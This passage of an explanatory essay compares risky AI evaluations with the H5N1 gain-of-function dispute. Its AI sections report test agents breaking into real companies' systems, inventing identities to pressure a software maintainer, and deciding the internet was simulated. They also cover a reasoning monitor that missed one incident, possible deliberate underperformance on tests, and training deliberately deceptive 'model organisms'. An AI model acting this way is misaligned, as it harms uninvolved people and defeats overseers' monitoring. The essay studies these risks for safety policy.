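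Some of OpenAI's evidence supports people who put more weight on the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. A model's danger can therefore depend heavily on its set-up, and evaluators who remove safeguards to see its full ability are testing it under the conditions where it is most likely to do harm.

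One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get. AISI is more guarded, saying that its own design choices partly enabled what happened, that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

In September Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The terms were broader than in the OpenAI review because METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. AISI also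 planned a review by METR.

### Did the models think the targets were real?

If the agents really believed they were attacking a simulation, we can infer little from their conduct about how they would treat real people. The evidence on whether they believed this differs from model to model.

In the clearest of Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Its error was mainly about permission. Anthropic found that the model had assumed the company was a permitted target because it could reach the company from the test and the names matched. When researchers replayed parts of the run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

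Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Early in its run it noted that publishing the software would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to admit possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

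These experiments suggest that the stated belief did not drive the model's actions. But they cannot show what it believed, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence of a mismatch between what it wrote and its internal state.

The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped the attack as soon as it realised its mistake. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism that newer models behave better. But when its researchers replayed the run, the model usually continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

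Anthropic then recreated some of the conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In a separate replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result does not show what they would do in a real one.

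AISI describes its evidence so far as a "mixed picture" and cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent invented identities to win over a maintainer, which suggests it was treating him as someone it had to persuade, but it might have done the same if it thought the exchange was a game.

In these cases, suspecting a test made the models behave worse, or at least gave them an excuse to, whereas evaluators usually worry that it will make a model behave better. Anthropic was also trying out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An evaluator who tells a system that its world is simulated should therefore be sure that this is true.

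### What the realism was worth

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to pre-release tests against the risks it introduces. The 2026 cases provide evidence on both sides.

The realism of these tests did provide new information. OpenAI concluded that abilities models had previously shown only on practice networks also work against real systems. AISI says it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. An evaluator cannot learn from a sealed test environment whether a real maintainer would fall for invented identities, although AISI has since studied a similar kind of attack in full simulation.

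However, the incidents that produced this evidence harmed people who had never agreed to take part. Hugging Face's engineers had to contain an intrusion, a maintainer had to fend off a campaign of invented supporters, and a security company lost control of its credentials. The evidence is also weaker than a planned experiment would have produced, because nobody varied the conditions systematically while the agents were online. Anthropic warns against reading its three original incidents as a controlled comparison between models.

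The attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models and the actions that AISI recorded all happened during cybersecurity tests, none of which measured broad strategic capability. The agents did not have to win customers, keep allies for months or hold power while competitors, officials and courts resisted. In Anthropic's cases, the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

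Some elements of strategy appeared anyway. Mythos 5 needed an e-mail address to register an account, and a phone number to get the e-mail address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, all of which failed, before it found a free e-mail provider that did not require one. The agents at OpenAI divided up the work, made rules about who could veto an action and persuaded some agents to risk their own tasks to gather information for the rest. These are lower bounds on what the models can do. The results against people were weak, since the maintainer refused and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. A test designed to measure strategic capability would start by giving the system the money, accounts and contacts that these agents had to look for.

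## How did virologists argue over gain-of-function research?

Virologists argued over a similar choice more than a decade before AI evaluators faced theirs. H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread through the air from person to person. Governments wanted to know whether ordinary mutation could give it that ability. Researchers could look for clues in wild strains or try to make a strain that spread through the air.

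Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison produced versions of H5N1 that passed through the air between ferrets. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) explains that virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model for human flu. Fouchier announced his result at a meeting in Malta in 2011, and Kawaoka's similar result came out later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

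The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government committee, to review them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results already submitted to a journal because someone might misuse them. The journals eventually published both papers, and the argument turned to whether anyone should do more such experiments.

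### The case for and against

Supporters expected the work to prove that the threat was real, since nobody could show conclusively that a few mutations were enough without making such a virus. They also expected it to give surveillance teams a list of warning signs to look for in wild strains, and to help governments decide which vaccines to prepare before a pandemic began. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists had announced their interest in similar work on H7N9, another bird flu.

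Critics feared accidents most. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens from 1975 to 2016, including three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in 2003 and 2004. Critics also worried that someone could steal a strain from a laboratory, or that a scientist could recreate one from published papers. They thought the practical benefits were small and that researchers could get most of them in safer ways.

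By 2014 the two sides had organised. The Cambridge Working Group, founded by 18 scientists, called for a halt to the research until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks. Scientists for Science, with 37 founding signatories, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that it was necessary for medicine. The virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements.

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

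*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, December 2014) showed how such an assessment might work. Workers in American biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

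Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain could kill 1% to 60% of those infected. For a population of 7 billion, they estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because their inputs give about 17 million. Their final result, an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory does this work, is consistent with 17 million.

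Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He accepted the critics' method but objected that they had used the record of ordinary laboratories and ignored his own laboratory's precautions. None of the four infections in that record involved a virus. At Erasmus, only ten people had access to the facility, and they handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. All were vaccinated against the strain under study, took antiviral drugs after any incident, and went into quarantine if they might have been exposed.

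Fouchier gave each precaution a number and multiplied the numbers. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would occur far less often than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible because the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

His range, for a laboratory with ten workers, is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from and includes the objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby published the same day in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

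| Fouchier's step | Reduction in risk | The critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, per worker with access | About 14 times | No cases in so small a record does not show that the rate is tiny, and many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | A vaccine may not exist or work for a new strain, and the accident record already includes vaccinated workers |
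| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure |
| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 times | Probably 5 to 8 times, if all goes well |
| Quarantine | 100 times | The number is arbitrary, and staff must detect the infection before it spreads |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times | This contradicts the original reason for the experiments |

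Three round numbers that Fouchier used for the effect of precautions (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000 in the gap between the estimates. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. He admitted that nobody had measured how much each precaution helped, and he called his figures conservative, which is true only if the precautions work at least that well.

Multiplying the factors is also valid only if the precautions fail independently, but several fail together. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure takes no drugs and doesn't go into quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that investigators could not find a direct cause for most laboratory infections. If one infected worker in ten never notices the exposure, quarantine can reduce onward spread by at most a factor of 10, however strictly the hospital enforces it, because that worker goes home as usual.

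Precautions inside a building also don't protect people elsewhere if a virus leaves it by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved anthrax, Ebola and bird flu material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know what it contained. The people who received it had no reason to take special care.

With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is not far below the 0.2% Fouchier was disputing. He also noted that laboratory infections had rarely spread to other people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* confirms that none of the 11 infections reported in the US from 2004 to 2010 did. But with only 11 cases, the chance of onward spread could be as high as 24%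 per infection, and none of the 11 was flu.

The critics' estimate has weaknesses too, most of which Lipsitch and Inglesby listed. Laboratories that do this work usually have better containment than the ones in their data, and a strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But their count of laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which understates the accident rate at level 3. Using a second source, the record of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, they found a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year. They offered the calculation as an illustration and asked for people with no stake in the outcome to do it properly.

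The critics were also estimating the risk from laboratories in general, while Fouchier described one with unusually good precautions, run by people who had thought hard about them. A government that funds this research needs to know the risk from all the laboratories that will do it. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* cites a count of 14 laboratories working on bird flu viruses modified to spread in mammals as of 2017. At the critics' rate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, 14 laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic.

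The US government commissioned a risk estimate from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk. These figures cover the whole country, so Gryphon was more optimistic than Lipsitch and Inglesby, but its lowest figure is still more than 600,000 times Fouchier's highest one for his laboratory. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, by Gryphon's Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

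The critics' range is a more credible guide to policy, because Fouchier's estimate holds only if every precaution works as assumed every time, and the accident record gives little reason to expect that. But the true risk for a careful laboratory could be well below the critics' range, and nobody had the data to say how far below.

### If the ferret is a poor proxy

Fouchier also argued that the critics had exaggerated the danger to people, because his viruses had adapted to ferrets. Virologists have often made a virus less harmful to humans by growing it in other animals, and several vaccines come from strains weakened this way. He added that no ferret infected through the air in these experiments had died.

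Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the original papers had presented spread between ferrets as a sign of what might happen in people. Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Only six ferrets had caught the engineered virus through the air, and although none died, that result is statistically compatible with a death rate of up to 46%.

They then gave an example to show that the less ferret results apply to people, the safer the experiment is and the less anyone can learn about pandemics from it. Suppose that a quarter of the strains made in ferrets are deadly and contagious in people, the rest are harmless, and nobody knows which is which. The risk from making them falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still high. But health officials who search wild viruses for the same mutations will be looking for a harmless strain three times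 out of four.

Fouchier answered that a model can be useful without predicting human disease. Immunologists learn a great deal from mice, then check their findings before applying them to people. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker one of their use in surveillance, where officials have to act on a strain before anyone can check how it behaves in humans.

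*Robustness of the Ferret Model for Influenza Risk Assessment Studies* describes an exercise in which 11 laboratories tested the same two flu viruses in ferrets and reached consistent overall results. Small samples remain a problem, and agreement between laboratories does not show that people would respond as ferrets do.

### Safer ways to learn

In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani's *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* applied a rule from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. The rule permits an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits to humanity outweigh the risk and nobody could get them by safer means. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that other approaches would be safer and would do more to improve surveillance and vaccines. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, the critics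 acknowledged that the Code was written for experiments on medical volunteers, whereas a pandemic would endanger people who had never heard of the research. They thought the same principles should apply to risky research in general.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that money spent on making a dangerous flu strain can't be spent on better surveillance, new treatments or other flu research. They therefore thought the right comparison was between two research programmes of equal cost, one with the dangerous experiments and one without. They didn't accept unforeseen discoveries as a reason to prefer the dangerous programme, since safer research can produce them too.

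This argument is strong for surveillance and vaccines but weaker for proof that the threat is real, because a safer experiment could suggest that H5N1 was able to spread between mammals but not demonstrate it. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this and asked what the proof had changed. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and the two saw no discernible effect on preparations afterwards. The result has little practical value to a government that would prepare for a pandemic whatever the experiment showed, even though scientists may find it interesting.

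### From a 60-day pause to a ban

The researchers made the first concession. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year, and they ended it themselves.

In October 2014, a few months after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Scientists could still study the natural forms of these viruses. The NIH identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and the government later exempted seven. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) warned that a long pause could stop important work or drive it elsewhere.

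*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. The department would review proposals to enhance a *potential pandemic pathogen*, meaning one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Natural strains did not count as enhanced. The critics had won a review of these proposals but could see little of it. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began and to have senior officials sign each approval.

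A broader policy followed in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) wrote in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would still not learn much about the risky projects.

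A year later, in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal funding for any experiment that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. A single independent panel will review borderline proposals. Work done only on a computer is mostly exempt.

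These rules require scientists to judge, before an experiment, how likely it is to produce a dangerous result, but often they want to run it because they don't know. Proposals go to the panel if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, its leader must halt it and report it within 24 hours. A leader who fails to do so may lose federal funding for up to five years.

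Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the new US policy and reads it as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories will weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it.

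Much of the system was still unfinished in late 2026. The government gave itself until 18 October to set up the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance, while research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the panels are in place. The ban does not cover projects funded only with private money, but an institution that also receives federal funds for life sciences must report them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes in a newsletter dated 17 November that the government would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations.

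### What the experiments delivered

Fouchier and Kawaoka showed, as they had set out to, that a few changes could make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Before the experiments, experts had disagreed widely about the chance of an H5N1 pandemic, and Lipsitch and Inglesby found it hard to tell whether the result had changed those experts' views.

The CDC said it sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that ferret experiments had identified, and that such markers helped it recognise H7N9 as an immediate threat. Officials therefore used the results for surveillance, but it is unknown whether this improved their decisions, because nobody can say whether the strains they singled out were more dangerous than the rest.

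The 2009 flu pandemic is a reason for caution about using mutations as warning signs. The strain that caused it lacked one well-known warning mutation, so a search for that marker would have missed it. When the mutation later appeared in some samples of the same strain, it raised alarm but did not make the virus more contagious or harmful. Scientists knew of this marker before the disputed experiments, so its failure does not count against those experiments in particular, but it does show how much a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus.

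Officials have found ferret tests useful. Belser, Barclay and colleagues, including Fouchier, report in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* that the CDC and the World Health Organization both include transmission between ferrets in their tools for ranking pandemic threats. But laboratories can test wild viruses in ferrets without making stronger ones, and the 2014 pause generally allowed them to do so. Fouchier also cited papers in which other flu specialists credit the gain-of-function experiments with helping to choose vaccine strains. Neither he nor his critics identified an outbreak that the work had prevented or shortened.

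The two camps later found some common ground at a workshop held by the American Academy of Microbiology. Participants agreed that medicine needs research on infectious agents and that the contested experiments are a very small part of biology, according to *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023). They could not settle whether the ferret strains would spread among people, because the only direct test would be to infect somebody.

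## How far does the gain-of-function comparison hold for AI tests?

People who worry about dangerous AI tests often cite the dispute over gain-of-function research, but they apply the term to different kinds of work. Shevlane and colleagues reserve it for original research that gives a model a dangerous ability, especially a highly capable, general-purpose model. They do not use it for evaluations that only *fine-tune* an existing model (train it a little further) with off-the-shelf methods.

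*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term more broadly, for any work that deliberately trains a system to be harmful in order to learn its limits. It warns that researchers might uncover abilities much worse than they expected, and concludes that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* offers the broadest definition, suggesting that an AI system gains a function when it acquires an ability that no sane person wants it to have. One reader replied that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the only question is how dangerous the new function is. Another pointed out that the biological term covers particular functions, such as the ability to infect new hosts, but not a bacterium's new ability to make insulin.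 AI researchers would likewise have to name the functions they consider dangerous.

Dangerous strategic capability is difficult to define. The US policy of July 2026 could list seven outcomes of biological experiments, but companies want their models to plan, negotiate and raise money, and customers pay for these abilities. A definition that included them would cover much of ordinary AI development, and one that left them out would miss most of strategic capability.

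After the break-in at Hugging Face, security researchers began to talk about "AI lab leaks", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, made the same comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He supported the ban on funding for virology but opposed one for AI, and called for mandatory incident reporting instead. He also assumed that gain-of-function research caused the Covid pandemic, which nobody has established.

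### Revealing an ability or creating one

As far as anyone knows, the viruses that Fouchier and Kawaoka made did not exist before their experiments. A finished AI model already has whatever abilities its training gave it, so testing it without modification does not create a new danger as those experiments did. The test can still do harm if containment fails. OpenAI reports that hacking tests run by Irregular reached the public internet because of a configuration mistake, although Irregular had meant to isolate them. This is more like a laboratory mishandling a wild pathogen than engineering a new strain.

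It is harder to classify a test in which the evaluator adds tools, money and persistence until the model succeeds. GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more programming flaws with a better scaffold, though its *parameters* (the numbers set by training) were unchanged. A reasonable way to judge whether the evaluator has revealed a danger or created one is to ask whether a customer could have built the same set-up with ordinary effort. If so, the danger was already there. But if the evaluator spent six months with a team of specialists on a scaffold that nobody else has, she has made a new dangerous system, even though she never changed the model.

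A successful open-ended test of strategy makes an AI system more powerful, because part of the system's power lies in what it owns and whom it knows. An agent that turns $10,000 into $200,000, hires staff and wins the trust of a town's shopkeepers can do more at the end of the test than at the start, even though its parameters and scaffold haven't changed. A hacking agent is no stronger after passing a closed test, so the open-ended test is closer to gain-of-function research than a hacking test of the same model.

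Fine-tuning can also produce behavior the evaluator never intended. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined more than a million model responses and found the effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late, after a model had mastered the intended task, so researchers could avoid it by stopping the training early. An evaluator who fine-tunes a large model to find out how well it can hack might therefore also change how it tends to behave, especially if she keeps training to make sure she has drawn out its full ability.

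In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention a survey, taken before the original finding was public, in which experts considered such a result very unlikely. The US rules for virology rely on experts to judge in advance whether an experiment might have a dangerous outcome, so a similar rule for AI would probably have let the original experiment through.

### Building a misaligned model on purpose

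A model is *misaligned* if it behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that researchers deliberately build misaligned models in the laboratory, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to study it. They argued that nobody had strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model deceiving the people training it. Without examples, researchers could not tell how likely these failures were or which remedies worked.

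In one proposed experiment, researchers give a model the goal of telling users it hates them, while training it to give helpful and honest answers. A label on each conversation shows whether it belongs to training or to real use. The model can write in a private scratchpad that the training process never scores. After training, the researchers switch the label to "real use" and see whether the model returns to the hateful goal. If it does, they repeat the experiment with less help, for example by removing the label so that the model has to work out when training has ended.

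Hubinger and colleagues call this help "spoonfeeding", and want to reduce it in stages. At first, researchers show only that a model can behave badly when they train or instruct it to. Later they look for the same behaviour in a set-up that makes it likely, then in normal training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. Building a model organism in the early stages is a clear case of creating a danger. By the last stage, researchers would be finding a fault that ordinary training had produced, which is closer to testing a finished model.

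The plan also becomes more hazardous as it proceeds. Researchers would first study the parts of an AI takeover separately, such as a bad goal, deception, and a model's awareness of its own situation, and then combine them in one demonstration. A model with one of these traits may be harmless, but a capable model with all of them is the system that safety researchers fear most.

Hubinger and colleagues discussed the objection that their models might cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. They gave several reasons to think the risk was small in 2023:

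- Even the best models failed tests of autonomous replication and were too weak to do significant harm.
- The researchers would only fine-tune existing models, and they did not expect this to make the models much more capable.
- They would not release the misaligned models to the public.
- Starting early meant that they could work with the smallest models that showed each failure.

The first reason no longer holds for leading models, because by 2026 agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The second may still be true but is less reassuring, because someone can train a strong model to deceive without making it more capable. The third depends on the developer's security and on other researchers' choices. Turner and colleagues, for example, offer their new data for producing misaligned models as a tool for further research. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that people should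 reconsider the risks after some progress, so their 2023 reasoning does not justify the same experiments on a 2026 model.

The advice to use small models has held up best. Training a weak model to outwit a weak supervisor adds almost nothing to the danger outside the lab. To test whether their monitoring would catch sabotage, researchers can train a model to insert a bug that deletes one worthless file. But some faults may appear only in large models, as emergent misalignment mostly did in the 2026 study, and researchers can't study those in small, harmless ones.

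Model organisms also share the weakness of the ferret experiments. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared his work to mouse studies, and a mouse is informative only if its disease resembles the human one. If researchers produce deception by instructing a model to deceive, a remedy that works on it may fail on a model that learned deception some other way. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and recommend producing each fault by several methods. A later reviewer of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that much can be learned from the early, artificial examples about what will happen outside the laboratory, but had more faith in the later stages.

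The models are more clearly useful for testing detectors. If a company claims that its checks would expose a deceptive model, an outsider can have it run them on a model known to deceive. If the checks miss the planted deception, the claim is false, however artificial the example. Finding it is weaker evidence for the claim, because a naturally deceptive model might hide better. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) covers two later papers from the same programme, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*.

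### Where an AI system is unlike a virus

An escaped virus copies itself in every host, and nobody can switch it off. An AI agent needs computers to run on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on outside systems while their model stayed on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the runs. A developer loses this advantage if a thief, or the model itself, copies the parameters to other computers. It also helps little if the developer notices the attack late.

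IBTimes UK argues that AI leaks are harder to contain than pathogen leaks, because a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs only an open connection. The argument is fair about speed. In the attack that Hugging Face reconstructed, agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days and went from one compromised process to administrator rights over several groups of servers in 13 hours. But a slower leak can be harder to reverse, since a flu pandemic can infect a quarter of humanity after its source has closed. A strategic agent's effects are only partly reversible, because its developer can stop it but cannot take back every payment it has made or change the mind of everyone it has persuaded.

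The forum post *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* suggests tentatively that accidents are less of a worry in AI than in biology, because a dangerous component does nothing until somebody deliberately builds it into a model. That is true of a stored file, but the 2026 incidents show that it isn't true of a running agent with tools. The post also argues that malicious use is a bigger worry in AI, since anyone could add a published component to an otherwise harmless model.

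In both fields, the people at risk have not agreed to the experiment. The known harm from AI tests is much smaller than the harm from a pandemic, but testing a system that might gain power over a whole society would put as many people at risk as the virology experiments do.

The results of AI tests are clearly easier to act on than the ferret results were. Critics of the ferret experiments could not see what decision the finding had changed, but an AI evaluator usually tests the model a company plans to sell. The result can lead directly to a delay, tighter security or a restricted release, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. This advantage is smaller for model organisms, because the misaligned model is a stand-in for another model that might go wrong.

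The comparison is weaker because an AI model, unlike a flu virus, may understand the experiment and behave differently when it is watched. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a model which reasons at length before answering could recognise a METR test it had seen online. Such a model could deliberately underperform, and it could also look for gaps in the containment. The chance of an escape therefore depends partly on the model's behaviour, which makes it harder to estimate than the rate of accidents such as torn gloves in a virus lab.

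The two fields also differ in who pays. The US government helped fund the ferret experiments and can restrict such work by withholding money. AI companies pay for most of their own tests, and they often sell the abilities they test for. A more contagious bird flu had no commercial market, but a model with greater strategic ability will probably appear whether or not anyone tests for it.

### What it would take to justify a ban

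Some critics conclude from the comparison that AI researchers should not run dangerous tests at all, while others conclude that somebody should review the tests before they start. A ban is harder to justify because it depends on four assumptions, which fit some kinds of AI work much better than others.

| What a ban assumes | Testing a finished model as it is | Adding tools, money and persistence | Training a misaligned or dangerous model |
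|---|---|---|---|
| The test adds a danger that would not otherwise exist | Little, if the developer will release the model anyway | Yes, if the set-up goes beyond what users could build | Yes, unless ordinary training produces the same fault |
| The harm could be vast and irreversible | Unlikely if containment holds | Possible with a strong model and wide reach | Unlikely with a weak model, possible with a strong one |
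| Safer work would teach as much | Doubtful, since this is already one of the safer options | Probably for planning, probably not for how a real society would respond | Often, because a weaker model may show the same fault |
| A ban would keep the danger from appearing | No, because the developer still has the model | Only if it also binds customers | Unknown |

The last entry is "unknown" because it depends on the question the researchers are trying to answer. If models rarely become deceptive unless trained to, laboratories that build deceptive models create most of the danger. But if deception arises easily in ordinary training, they add little danger and may provide the only warning. Virologists faced the same difficulty, because their experiments mattered most if nature was likely to produce a similar strain and added the most danger if it was not.

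The case for a ban is therefore strongest for two kinds of work. One is an open-ended test that gives a strong, unreleased model more money, tools and freedom than any customer could give it. The other is training a strong model to be both capable and deceptive while it has access to the outside world. The case is weakest for closed tests of finished models, because banning those would leave companies free to build and sell the same models while knowing less about them.

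A ban that followed the virology model consistently would have to cover some training as well as testing. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators could one day list high-risk or forbidden training methods, and that developers might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before a risky training run. Such rules would be closer to the US policy's list of forbidden outcomes than a ban on tests would be.

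The case for review rests on weaker assumptions. It requires that some tests endanger outsiders, that the testers' own judgement is insufficient, and that reviewers would spot dangerous proposals often enough to justify the delay. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for the first two. The third is less certain, because reviewers would probably have approved the fine-tuning that led to emergent misalignment, and AISI's decision to allow open internet access was reasonable at the time.

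Reviewers can reduce this problem by reassessing projects as they proceed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that reviewers of biological research done with AI assess the model's capabilities, the intended use, the safeguards and the safer alternatives before work begins and again throughout the project. The US government adopted both review and a ban for virology, so the comparison does not force a choice between them.

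### Estimates from people with a stake

Fouchier, who wanted to continue his work, put its risk far lower than his critics did, but he published the numbers behind his estimate, so they could say which ones they disputed. AI researchers who judge the risk of their own work usually give no numbers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a common training method can strengthen some bad tendencies in a model, an effect an attacker could exploit. It describes this risk as "modest" and the benefit to defenders as substantially greater. That is probably right, since the attacker would already need to have trained the model on harmful data. But readers have to accept the comparison without an estimate of either the risk or the benefit.

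Even honest researchers will tend to underestimate the risk of the tests that take place. Suppose ten teams independently estimate the danger of the same test, and each is as likely to guess too low as too high. The lowest of the ten estimates will be too low 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5^10), and the team that made it is the most likely to go ahead. Asking every team to be more careful will not remove this error, because it comes from which team runs the test.

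The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes an older example of experts judging their own field. After the First World War, American chemists defended poison gas as the "most humane" weapon, and the American Chemical Society lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol, which banned it. The article argues that virologists later lost the public's trust because they treated the risks as a technical matter for specialists, and that they had little influence left by the time the government prepared to stop the research. Much of the distrust came from the suspicion that Covid began in a laboratory, so it is hard to know whether more openness would have prevented this.

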